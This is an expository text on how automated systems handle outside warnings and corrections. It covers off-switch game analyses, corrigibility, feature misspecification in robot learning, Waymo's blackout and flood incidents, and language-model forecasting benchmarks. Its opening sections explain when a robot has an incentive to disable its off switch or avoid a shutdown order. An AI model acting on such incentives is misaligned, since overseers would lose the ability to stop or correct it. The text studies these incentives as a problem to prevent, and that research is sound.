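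People also make mistakes. Suppose the person stops 5% of good actions and misses 10% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth 33.6, still better than 30. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 40, it expects to get 40 by acting and only 38 by waiting, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty should wait only if the person is perfectly rational. If the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive becomes

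$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the person lets the robot act, so the derivative measures how strongly the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. $P(C)$ is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is zero if the robot is certain. It is also zero if the person's decision does not depend on the action's value, as when lightning cuts the power.

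In a model without storms, the shopkeeper's warning, like the lightning, has no connection with how many loaves customers will want, so the software has no reason to wait for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues focus mainly on uncertainty about what the person wants, but they note that a robot that knew this exactly might still lack a key fact and choose something the person knows to be disastrous.

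Making machines very uncertain about everything can make them less useful. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff in which a robot that is too certain may resist being switched off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are only partly rational, a robot that leaves its switch alone must be uncertain, but this doesn't mean that any uncertainty is enough.

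### When the error is in the model

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition by Soares and colleagues of a *corrigible* system, one that cooperates with its creators' corrections despite incentives to resist them. The off-switch game suggests that a machine can be corrigible simply because it is uncertain. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this depends on the machine being uncertain about the right things. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the game, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals while learning what they are.)

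In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A person who knows which value is correct gives the robot an order. In 90% of cases the robot's software is correct. In the other 10% a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the order is, even if it learns from the order which value applies.

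The fault leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is −1.05. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot predicts a loss from obeying it.

Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded stop, which shuts it down on command regardless of what it calculates to be best. The person can order the safe action and, if the robot starts the risky one instead, order it to stop. The outcome is worth 1 when the software is correct and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

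A faulty robot might still avoid receiving the shutdown order. Designers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then a working robot would shut down too and do nothing useful. They could instead set the reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the order slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward. Carey leaves the problem unsolved, but recommends a small, simple stop module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

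Any method fails if somebody programs it wrongly, as a defender of the off-switch game could reply, but people need an off switch most when the rest of the system has gone wrong. The objection also applies without any programming error. The shop's software may work exactly as its designers intended and still have no variable for storms. It can then be uncertain about every number it calculates and still have no reason to act on a warning.

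### Obedience with missing features

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. In their model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its *features*, which are measurable aspects such as speed or cost:

$$R(s,a) = \theta^{T}\phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of action $a$ in situation $s$, and the weights $\theta$ describe how much the person cares about each. The robot has to estimate $\theta$. If its model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, an ideal robot of this kind will do better than an obedient one, because it can recognise a poor order and do what the person would have preferred.

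But the robot will never follow an instruction if no weights on its features could make that action the best choice. Suppose the shop's software can order 40, 70 or 100 loaves, and its only feature is the size of the order. It can learn from the shopkeeper whether larger or smaller orders are better, so it will choose either 100 or 40, but never 70, however often she asks for it. This is similar to the problem of a storm with zero probability, since no amount of evidence can lead the software to the right answer.

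Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models had missing or extra features. A robot that lacked features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had followed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct features, and still did better than a blindly obedient one. They conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few. This is good advice, but following it still requires someone to guess which features might matter.

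They also propose a test for missing features. It uses a robot that picks the weights under which the person's orders would have been most probable. With the right features, such a robot should nearly always agree with a person's first order, because it has no other orders to set against it. So the robot obeys for the first $B$ rounds, and for each round calculates what it would have done if that round's order had been the only one it had ever received. The share of agreements is

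$$\tilde{O}_1 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_a \hat\theta_1(h_i)^{T}\phi_i(a) = o_i\Big\}$$

where $o_i$ is the order in round $i$ and $\hat\theta_1(h_i)$ is the estimate based on that order alone. If the share is close to 1, the robot starts using its own judgment. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In simulations with ten trial rounds, this robot did better than an untested one when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

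The test can detect only features that affect the orders during the trial. If storms come on 2% of days, a ten-evening trial has an 82% chance of including none, and the software could then begin to overrule the shopkeeper just before the first storm.

Carey also warns that the robot may treat two actions as the same when the difference matters to the person. Suppose the shopkeeper always orders sliced bread, but the software has a single category for bread and gets unsliced loaves when it places the order itself. It will predict her orders perfectly throughout the trial and then order the wrong kind every day.

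Milli and colleagues recommend that machines eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now. They add that obedience should have limits. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

### Learning less from a puzzling correction

A robot that gets a correction can estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains the correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for this, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends it.

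In the main example, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm to change its path. The robot has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but none for its distance from the person. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from their body, and the push also happens to move it closer to the table. With an ordinary learning rule, the robot will infer that the person wants the cup nearer the table and will carry it lower from then on.

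The method assumes that a person chooses a push with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\, C_\theta}$$

where $C_\theta$ is the cost of the resulting movement, including the person's effort, under weights $\theta$. If $\beta$ is large, the person nearly always chooses a push that suits their goal. If $\beta$ is zero, the pushes are random. Researchers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push and use it as a measure of how well the robot's features explain what the person did. They call this *situational confidence*. In the 2018 version, the estimate is

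$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

where $u$ is the actual push, $k$ is the number of directions in which a push can vary, and $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount.

For example, suppose $k = 2$ and a downward push of strength 3 would have brought the cup as close to the table as the actual push did. If the person pushed down with strength 3 and sideways with strength 0.5, the difference in the brackets is 0.25 and $\hat\beta$ is 4. If the sideways part had strength 4, the difference is 16 and $\hat\beta$ is about 0.06. A person who only wanted the cup lower would be unlikely to push that hard sideways, so the push was probably meant to change something other than the cup's height.

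The robot then updates its weights with

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \alpha\, w\,(\Phi_{\text{corrected}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the total of each feature along a path, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $w$ is the probability that the robot's features can explain the push. An ordinary learning rule has $w = 1$. When $w$ is near zero, the robot hardly changes its weights. To relate $\hat\beta$ to $w$, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm for a stated reason, and then calculated $\hat\beta$ with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model. It was significantly higher when the model included the feature.

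Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. In some tasks it carried the cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, its model lacked the feature that people were asked to correct. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ had significantly less error than one that always assumed its model could explain the corrections. When the model included the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning in the robot that estimated $\beta$, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push the model can't explain prevents unwanted learning but doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

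Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight human error. This happens when the features it has explain a correction fairly well, even though the person had something else in mind. They expect the mistake to become more common as models become richer, because a rich model can explain almost any correction. Only many varied corrections would show that no single explanation fits them all.

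A robot can be confident in a wrong explanation when its model lacks the right one. In one experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm along a path that kept a cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting point, the robot correctly had low confidence in all its explanations. From another, some of the paths also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. Given such a path, it inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on inferring goals from actions. An action that suits two goals equally well can't make a machine certain which one the person has, even if the person always acts optimally.

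A system can also mistake a report its model can explain for one it cannot. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the mathematically best path went straight down to the table and stayed there. A single demonstration therefore fit the robot's model poorly, even though the model included the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations together, the robot reached the correct answer.

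### Teaching the missing feature

A system can ask for help when its confidence is low. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, a robot that can't explain a correction asks the person to teach it the feature it lacks.

The person does this with *feature traces*. To teach the robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, for example, they place the arm above the laptop and move it away until it is far enough, then repeat this from different heights and in different directions. The feature should be close to 1 at the start of each trace, close to 0 at the end, and should fall along the way. Every pair of positions in a trace therefore supplies a comparison. A trace with 39 positions, the average in the study, provides 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns a feature $\phi$ that fits these comparisons, with some allowance for human error:

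$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the correction it couldn't explain to adjust that weight.

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with one that learns everything from complete demonstrations of the task. With up to ten traces or demonstrations, their method came closer to the true goal in all three test tasks. They also asked 12 people who didn't know the method to teach features to a simulated arm. These features were less accurate than an expert's but much better than untrained ones, and robots that used them still beat the method based on demonstrations. However, all of the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which feature to teach. Somebody who pushes a robot away may not be able to say what bothered them, and a feature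 such as "comfort" may be too abstract to show with a robot arm. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can also teach a series of features in advance and then show the robot how to combine them.

Unlike the learner that gained a storm variable through conflicting advice, this robot learns what its new variable means from examples, but the examples contain only things it already measures. The robot had data on the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, including the laptop, and lacked only a feature that combined them correctly. The bread shop can't teach its software about storms this way if the software receives only sales figures, which may be the same before a storm as on any other evening.

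### Obey, weigh or discount

A system can obey a report, weigh it as evidence, or discount it if the system's model can't explain it. We can compare these policies using a robot that delivers bread through an underpass. If the underpass is flooded, the robot gets stuck and the shop loses 200 minutes. A detour adds ten minutes. Suppose floods are as common as the storms at the start of this section, and people report them just as reliably.

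Without a report, the robot loses an average of 4 minutes by driving through the underpass, so it should go that way. A report raises the chance of a flood to 27% and the expected loss to 54 minutes, so the robot should take the detour. The table shows the minutes lost on one trip after somebody reports a flood.

| Policy | Report is true | Report is wrong | Average if 27% of reports are true |
|---|---|---|---|
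| Obey | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weigh, with a flood variable | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weigh, without a flood variable | 200 | 0 | 54 |
| Discount if unexplained | 200 | 0 | 54 |

In the last row, the robot has no flood variable. Discounting the report doesn't help tonight's delivery, but it protects what the robot has learned. A robot that tries to explain the same report with the variables it has may conclude that the shopkeeper dislikes busy roads, and start avoiding them all over town. Discounting is much safer if the robot can stop and ask when it doesn't understand, as Bobu and colleagues suggest for people and robots working together.

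Obeying the reports and weighing them give the same result here because the reports are fairly good. If somebody's reports are equally common on wet and dry days, a robot that weighs them will learn to drive on, while one that obeys them will keep taking detours. But the first robot can learn this only if it finds out whether the underpass was flooded. It doesn't see the underpass when it takes the detour, so it needs a camera there or another person to check.

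An honest mistake and a deliberate falsehood delay the robot equally on a single trip, but they differ over many trips because honest people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, which the robot can estimate from past reports. Somebody who wants to disrupt deliveries can choose when and how often to send reports, so the 27% figure doesn't apply to them. A robot that follows every report and makes 30 trips a day could lose five hours a day.

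A robot that weighs reports can also be misled if it counts messages instead of sources. Three independent reports would raise the chance of a flood to over 99%, but three messages from one person may contain no more information than the first. A designer can reduce this risk by having the robot check who sent each message and count repeated claims from the same source only once.

Discounting reports that the model can't explain doesn't protect against false reports in general, because a false report may be easy to explain. If the robot's model has a variable for traffic but none for floods, the robot may accept a false report of a traffic jam and reject a true report of a flood.

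### Requests for caution

A designer could make the system accept requests for caution, such as "slow down" or "keep out", on weaker evidence than requests to relax. In the underpass example, a detour adds ten minutes and a flood adds 200. The detour is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%, and one fairly reliable warning is enough to justify it.

Now suppose the robot has good reason to think there is a 90% chance that the underpass is flooded, and somebody reports that it is clear. People report this 90% of the time when the underpass is clear and 5% of the time when it is flooded. After one report, the chance of a flood is 33%, so the robot should still take the detour. After a second, independent report, the chance falls to under 3%, and the robot can drive through.

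A robot with a flood variable can work this out without a special rule. The rule is useful for events that the robot's model leaves out. A designer who knows that getting stuck is much worse than a detour can let people close a road without giving a reason the robot understands, and require more evidence to reopen it. Carey's hard-coded stop works similarly. It turned an average loss into a gain because stopping carried no penalty and didn't depend on the faulty calculation.

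The two car examples from Milli and colleagues also fit the rule, since the owner wants to slow down in the snow and the child would turn off a protection. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an exception, in which a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They argue that giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Pressing the switch seems like a request for caution, but a car that stops in the middle of a road may be in more danger than one that keeps going. The designer has to decide which action is cautious in each situation, and sometimes, as with the shop's bread order, no action is cautious.

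A system that accepts reports easily is also easy to bring to a halt. If anyone can close a road with one message, a prankster can close many. Each closure does little harm, but together they may do more damage than an occasional flood. Limiting how many roads one person can close would contain this damage, but it could also hinder an honest person during a real flood that affects a whole district.

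A single honest mistake can waste a lot of time if nobody lifts the restriction. After one report, the chance of a flood is 27%, and avoiding the underpass adds ten minutes to each trip. If more than about seven trips remain that day, the shop would lose less on average by risking one robot to find out than by continuing the detours. It would usually lose even less by sending a person to look. The shop could therefore let anyone close the underpass for the next few trips, and require somebody to check it before the closure continues.

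## What happened when a blackout and storms met a robotaxi fleet?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Between December 2025 and November 2026, a blackout and a series of storms left some of its cars blocking junctions or standing in floodwater.

These cars had far more information than the bread shop's software. Waymo (2022) wrote that its driving software needs information about the current weather, partly because wet roads create reflections and fog and rain alter the sensor data. A missing variable therefore can't explain everything that went wrong. A car may also detect a hazard and respond badly, a warning from outside may come too late, or there may be too few people to answer the cars' requests for help. Nearly all the evidence about the software comes from the company, while the evidence about what the cars did in traffic comes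 mostly from passengers, passers-by and city officials.

### The blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes videos of the cars at blocked junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Tow-truck operators said they spent hours removing cars before service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

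Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally requests confirmation from a person. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the blackout caused a spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already full.

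When the software has low confidence about how to proceed, the car contacts a remote team, and a member of staff sends back advice. Gizmodo's *Waymo Released a Revealing Postmortem on Its San Francisco Blackout Meltdown* quotes the company's description of this work. Staff can indicate that a lane is closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path for the car "to consider". The software still does the driving and may reject the advice.

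A small increase in requests can cause long delays. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes a minute. If nine requests arrive every minute, the team keeps up. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, and after an hour a car that asks for help waits 12 minutes. Waymo's post doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays.

The order in which a team answers the cars also matters. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Advice to a car at the back of such a jam is useless until the car at the front moves, so a team that treats each car separately may answer the wrong one first. Smith also argues that a car that waits by stopping in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't stop should arguably rank one level lower on the industry's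 scale of automation than a car that keeps moving safely or finds a safe place to stop.

Before Waymo published its explanation, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote staff. Smith also considered this, and the possibility that the cars had rejected everything the staff recommended. Waymo's explanation points to a shortage of human capacity and includes neither possibility, though lost connections could have added to the delays.

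Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Its main remedy was to give all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could pass dark signals "more decisively". The company doesn't explain how the software uses this information, but we can see why it might help. Suppose a car's cameras see no light at a junction. The chance that the signal really is dark is

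$$P(\text{dark}\mid\text{no light seen}) = \frac{p}{p + e\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of signals that are dark and $e$ is the chance that the cameras miss a working light. If both are one in a thousand, the car can be only 50% sure, and it makes sense to ask a person. If the car knows that the power is out and that nine signals in ten nearby are dark, the figure rises to 99.99%. One message about the outage could then replace hundreds of separate requests. In the example of the ten staff, cutting requests by a quarter would be enough to keep the queue from growing.

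With this remedy, staff will make fewer checks and so have fewer chances to notice a car's mistake. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, where the rule for four-way stops doesn't apply. A car can't detect those officers from information about power cuts. That information also won't help in other kinds of emergency. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Axios that the blackout was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, thought the blackout itself should have been an obvious case to prepare for, since California often loses power.

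People who saw the problem also had trouble reaching the company. When San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles, he called the chief executive to ask that the cars be removed, and the company complied. Waymo said it had coordinated closely with the city throughout the outage, but Lurie said the city needed a direct line to the company during such events.

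Five days after the blackout, Waymo received an outside warning in time to act on it. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that officials issued a flash flood warning for the Bay Area early on Christmas Day, and that Waymo paused its service there because of it.

### A car that detected the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in a mandatory recall filing that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept the car into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

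So the software could represent a flooded lane, and even the possibility that the water was too deep to cross, but it responded wrongly. Waymo defined the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow down without stopping after detecting such a lane. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, where the main danger is skidding, but a car that only slows down can still drive into deep water.

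Waymo left the filing's space for the cause of the defect blank. The software may have underestimated the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. Part of the problem would then be how it represented the water. Or its designers may have made it less likely to stop on fast roads, where another car might hit the robotaxi from behind. In that case, the software could have represented the water adequately and still chosen the wrong action.

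Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo owned them all and had already changed their operating limits on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to bar them from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim measure restricted when and where the cars could drive but did not change how they responded to water. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

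### Flooding before the alert

Limits tied to the weather work only if somebody knows about the weather in time. During a storm in Atlanta on 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour before the company recovered it. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the rain flooded the streets before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo uses these alerts, along with other signals, to prepare its fleet.

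Part of the problem was timing, because the outside source's alert came too late for the cars to use. But a late alert doesn't explain why a car with its own sensors drove into water. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, was riding in another Waymo car that day. She reported that a journey that should have taken 20 minutes took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times. The first time, it pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. The second time, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. The third time, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, which had more water, although cars in the left-hand lane were getting through more easily.

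If Knudsen is right about the speed, the second incident differs from the one in San Antonio, where the car slowed down. The software may not have detected the water, or may have treated it as harmless. At the bridge, the other cars were a clue to the depth of each lane, and the software either didn't use that clue or gave more weight to something else, though a passenger can't tell which. The company said only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery, while "a handful" of others were temporarily held up.

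Knudsen also said that a customer service agent had to reverse the car out of the water twice. This seems to conflict with the company's account that its staff only advise the car, but a passenger may not be able to tell whether the car is following a path staff proposed or being driven remotely.

The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and the company didn't answer. If a main burst on a dry day, no forecast or weather alert would trigger the limits, so the car would have to rely on its own sensors, advice from remote staff, or a report from somebody nearby.

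By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, which Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists as Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. In Dallas and Houston, the company suspended service ahead of forecast storms. Smith told TTNews that pausing was right in the short term, but that a taxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

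### Stalled cars in San Francisco

On Wednesday, November 18, 2026, a Bay Area storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on downtown San Francisco, nearly as much as the area usually gets in the whole month, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in contact with local emergency managers.

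At about 10:20 that morning, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car was blocking one of the only passable lanes. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. The company paused its service around 11. The mayor later counted at least five cars stranded in flooded streets.

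This time the company knew about the storm in advance, but it chose to run fewer cars when, in hindsight, it should have run none. People made that decision, not the driving software. It shows that outside information can arrive early and still lead to too small a response.

The car on Oak Street made a different mistake from the one in San Antonio. It stopped for the water, which caused harm because other drivers needed the lane. A passer-by, Julia Daniel, could see that this lane was the shallowest. She posted a video on X, told Waymo that its car was creating a hazard and asked what it planned to do. She had useful information about that car, but a public post is a slow and unreliable way to reach the people who could advise it.

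Even some passengers struggled to get help. Edward Frazer wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer connect to support. He guessed that too many people were calling, though the staff who talk to passengers may not be the ones who advise the cars. Another passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, sat at a flooded junction for half an hour while other drivers honked. Staff moved the car remotely to the right-hand lane after several failed attempts.

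The day before the storm, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways for reasons unrelated to rain. Three cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were attempting to form a blockade, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The officers were trying to control traffic by how they drove, which a human driver would usually understand as an instruction to stay back. Software can easily detect patrol cars as vehicles, but it is much harder for it to interpret what the officers mean by driving that way.

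### A pause before the next storm

Service resumed on Thursday the 19th, with more storms on the way. After several days of talks with the city about the forecasts, Waymo announced on Sunday the 22nd that it would pause its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. the next day. In a post quoted by ABC News, the company cited forecasts of severe storms, "historic King Tides, and public safety advisories". King tides are the highest tides of the year.

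Rain-based limits would miss tidal flooding. Lurie warned that low streets near the waterfront could flood with little or no rain. Scientists can predict the tides from the positions of the moon and sun, so the city could warn the company days ahead. A car that relied on rain-based limits and its own cameras might get no warning until it reached the water.

Waymo said it also paused service to keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. That reason didn't depend on how well its cars could drive. They had got in the way of emergency vehicles during the blackout, and in a flood even a car that waits safely may delay an ambulance.

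The forecasts were partly right. By Monday, the rain and wind were expected to be milder than the mayor had first warned, as World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reports. But on Tuesday, San Francisco recorded its highest November water levels in more than 40 years. The sea flooded parts of the city and of nearby Pacifica, though Thanksgiving travellers mostly avoided the disruption that officials had feared, according to The Straits Times' *‘King tide’ waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026).

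No taxis could get stuck while the service was paused, but nobody can tell from this whether the pause prevented any accidents. Like the bread shop when its robot took the detour, the company didn't learn what would have happened otherwise. After the Atlanta storm, Smith said that Waymo needed data on floods and would probably have to do a lot of driving to get it, some of it with people supervising at the wheel. The company could do that driving while its taxi service is closed, as long as the cars stay out of the way of the emergency crews.

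## Does a system that reads ordinary language still have this problem?

The bread shop could replace its storm box with a text box and have a language model read whatever the shopkeeper types. A *language model* is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question in ordinary language. If she types "Big storm tomorrow, and the road from the bakery may flood," nobody has to add a storm variable first, because the model already connects storms with empty streets and floods with late deliveries.

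There is a strong case that a system that reads ordinary language doesn't have this problem. Many of the systems described so far couldn't use a report because their designers hadn't made a place for it. The evacuation planner COPE had no category for a toll collectors' strike, and the drone in HARPS had no way to represent an escape by helicopter. A language model can read both reports, as well as one about a burst water main or a supermarket giving away bread. It can follow McCarthy's puzzle-solver when he proposes a bridge, then a helicopter, and then objects that the boat might leak. It also has much of the background knowledge that a list of probabilities lacks, so it can work out how storms relate to rain without help.

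The old software estimated $P(\text{future sales} \mid \text{past sales})$. The new software estimates

$$P(\text{future sales} \mid \text{past sales},\ \text{text})$$

and the text can be any sentence at all. Designers no longer have to decide in advance which events the system can hear about.

But having the concept of a storm changes the order only if three more things happen. Somebody has to tell the system that a storm is coming. The system has to judge how far demand will fall. And the result has to reach the program that places the order. This table shows what happens on the first day of the usual storm, when customers want 40 loaves:

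| What goes wrong | Order | Loaves wasted |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no concept of a storm | 100 | 60 |
| It has the concept, but nobody mentions the storm | 100 | 60 |
| It hears of the storm, but expects demand to fall by only 20% | 80 | 40 |
| It expects demand of 40, but the ordering program never gets the figure | 100 | 60 |
| Nothing | 40 | 0 |

Even if the system always has the concept and each of the other steps independently works 90% of the time, all the steps will work in only 73% of storms.

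The failure in the fourth row is easy to produce. A language model might write the shopkeeper a sensible warning while an older program, which takes only numbers, sends the order. The figure also has to reach the part of the system that learns. If it only replaces the order, the forecast after the storm will still be too low, as it is after any other override. The problem also occurs outside shops. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater and still drove in.

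### Forecasts that depend on a sentence

In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to measure whether forecasting programs can use text. Each of its 71 tasks combines a series of numbers with a short passage needed for a good forecast. The numbers come mostly from real records, such as traffic, electricity use, cash withdrawals and fire-brigade callouts. The researchers wrote every passage by hand, and colleagues reviewed each task. Eleven people who checked the tasks judged the text useful about 95% of the time.

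In one task, the history shows ordinary electricity use in a city, and the text says a heatwave will last about three hours and raise consumption to about five times its usual level. The researchers edited the later numbers to contain that surge. In another task, withdrawals from a cash machine drop almost to zero every other week. The text explains that this was due to maintenance and that there will be none in future, so the right forecast ignores those weeks, much as the shopkeeper excludes storm days from the record.

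Each program makes 25 forecasts per case, and the scoring compares the whole set with what happened. The basic measure is the *continuous ranked probability score*,

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E|X-X'|$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are two forecasts drawn at random from the set. Lower is better. Suppose customers want 40 loaves. If every forecast is 100, the score is 60. If half are 40 and half are 100, it is 15, while a set of forecasts that are all 70 scores 30. The measure therefore rewards a program for admitting that it doesn't know which of two things will happen.

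Williams and colleagues then give half the weight to the period that the text is about, however short it is:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CRPS}_{\text{event}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{CRPS}_{\text{other}} + 10\,\text{CRPS}(v, 0)\Big]$$

The first two terms are averages over the days inside that period and the days outside it. The quantity $v$ measures how far the forecasts break any limit stated in the text, and $\alpha$ puts tasks with different units on one scale. If a program is wrong by 60 loaves on each of two stormy days in a week and right on the other five days, its plain average error is about 17 loaves, but with this weighting it is 30, before scaling.

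| Forecaster | Score without text | Score with text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B (language model) | 0.473 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o (language model) | 0.441 | 0.274 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B (very small language model) | 0.305 | 0.463 |
| Chronos-Large (numbers only) | 0.326 | – |
| ARIMA (standard statistical method) | 0.475 | – |

The text cut the best model's error by about two thirds. Without the text, the same model was less accurate than Chronos, a neural network that takes only numbers, so its advantage came from reading the text. The smallest model was less accurate with the text than without it.

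GPT-4o beat its rivals on most tasks but had a poor average because of a few enormous errors. Williams and colleagues call a forecast a *significant failure* if it misses by at least 500% of the range of the true values. For a shop where demand runs from 40 to 100 loaves, that would be an error of at least 300 loaves. One of GPT-4o's failures came on a task whose text used scientific notation. The researchers limited the score for such a forecast to 5, but one failure can still raise the average substantially. If 99 forecasts score 0.1 and one scores 5, the average is 0.149. A cap on the order would protect the shop from such errors, but not from ordering 80 loaves when it needs 40.

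The benchmark is better evidence that models can follow a sentence than that they can judge an event's effect. The heatwave passage gives the size of the surge, so the model only has to multiply by five. The shopkeeper would similarly have to estimate the storm's effect before typing "A storm will cut sales to 40% of normal for two days." Other tasks do require reasoning, such as forecasting a new solar plant's output from the information that its climate resembles a neighbouring state's. But 24 of the 71 tasks involve following direct instructions of some kind.

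### Explaining the effect without applying it

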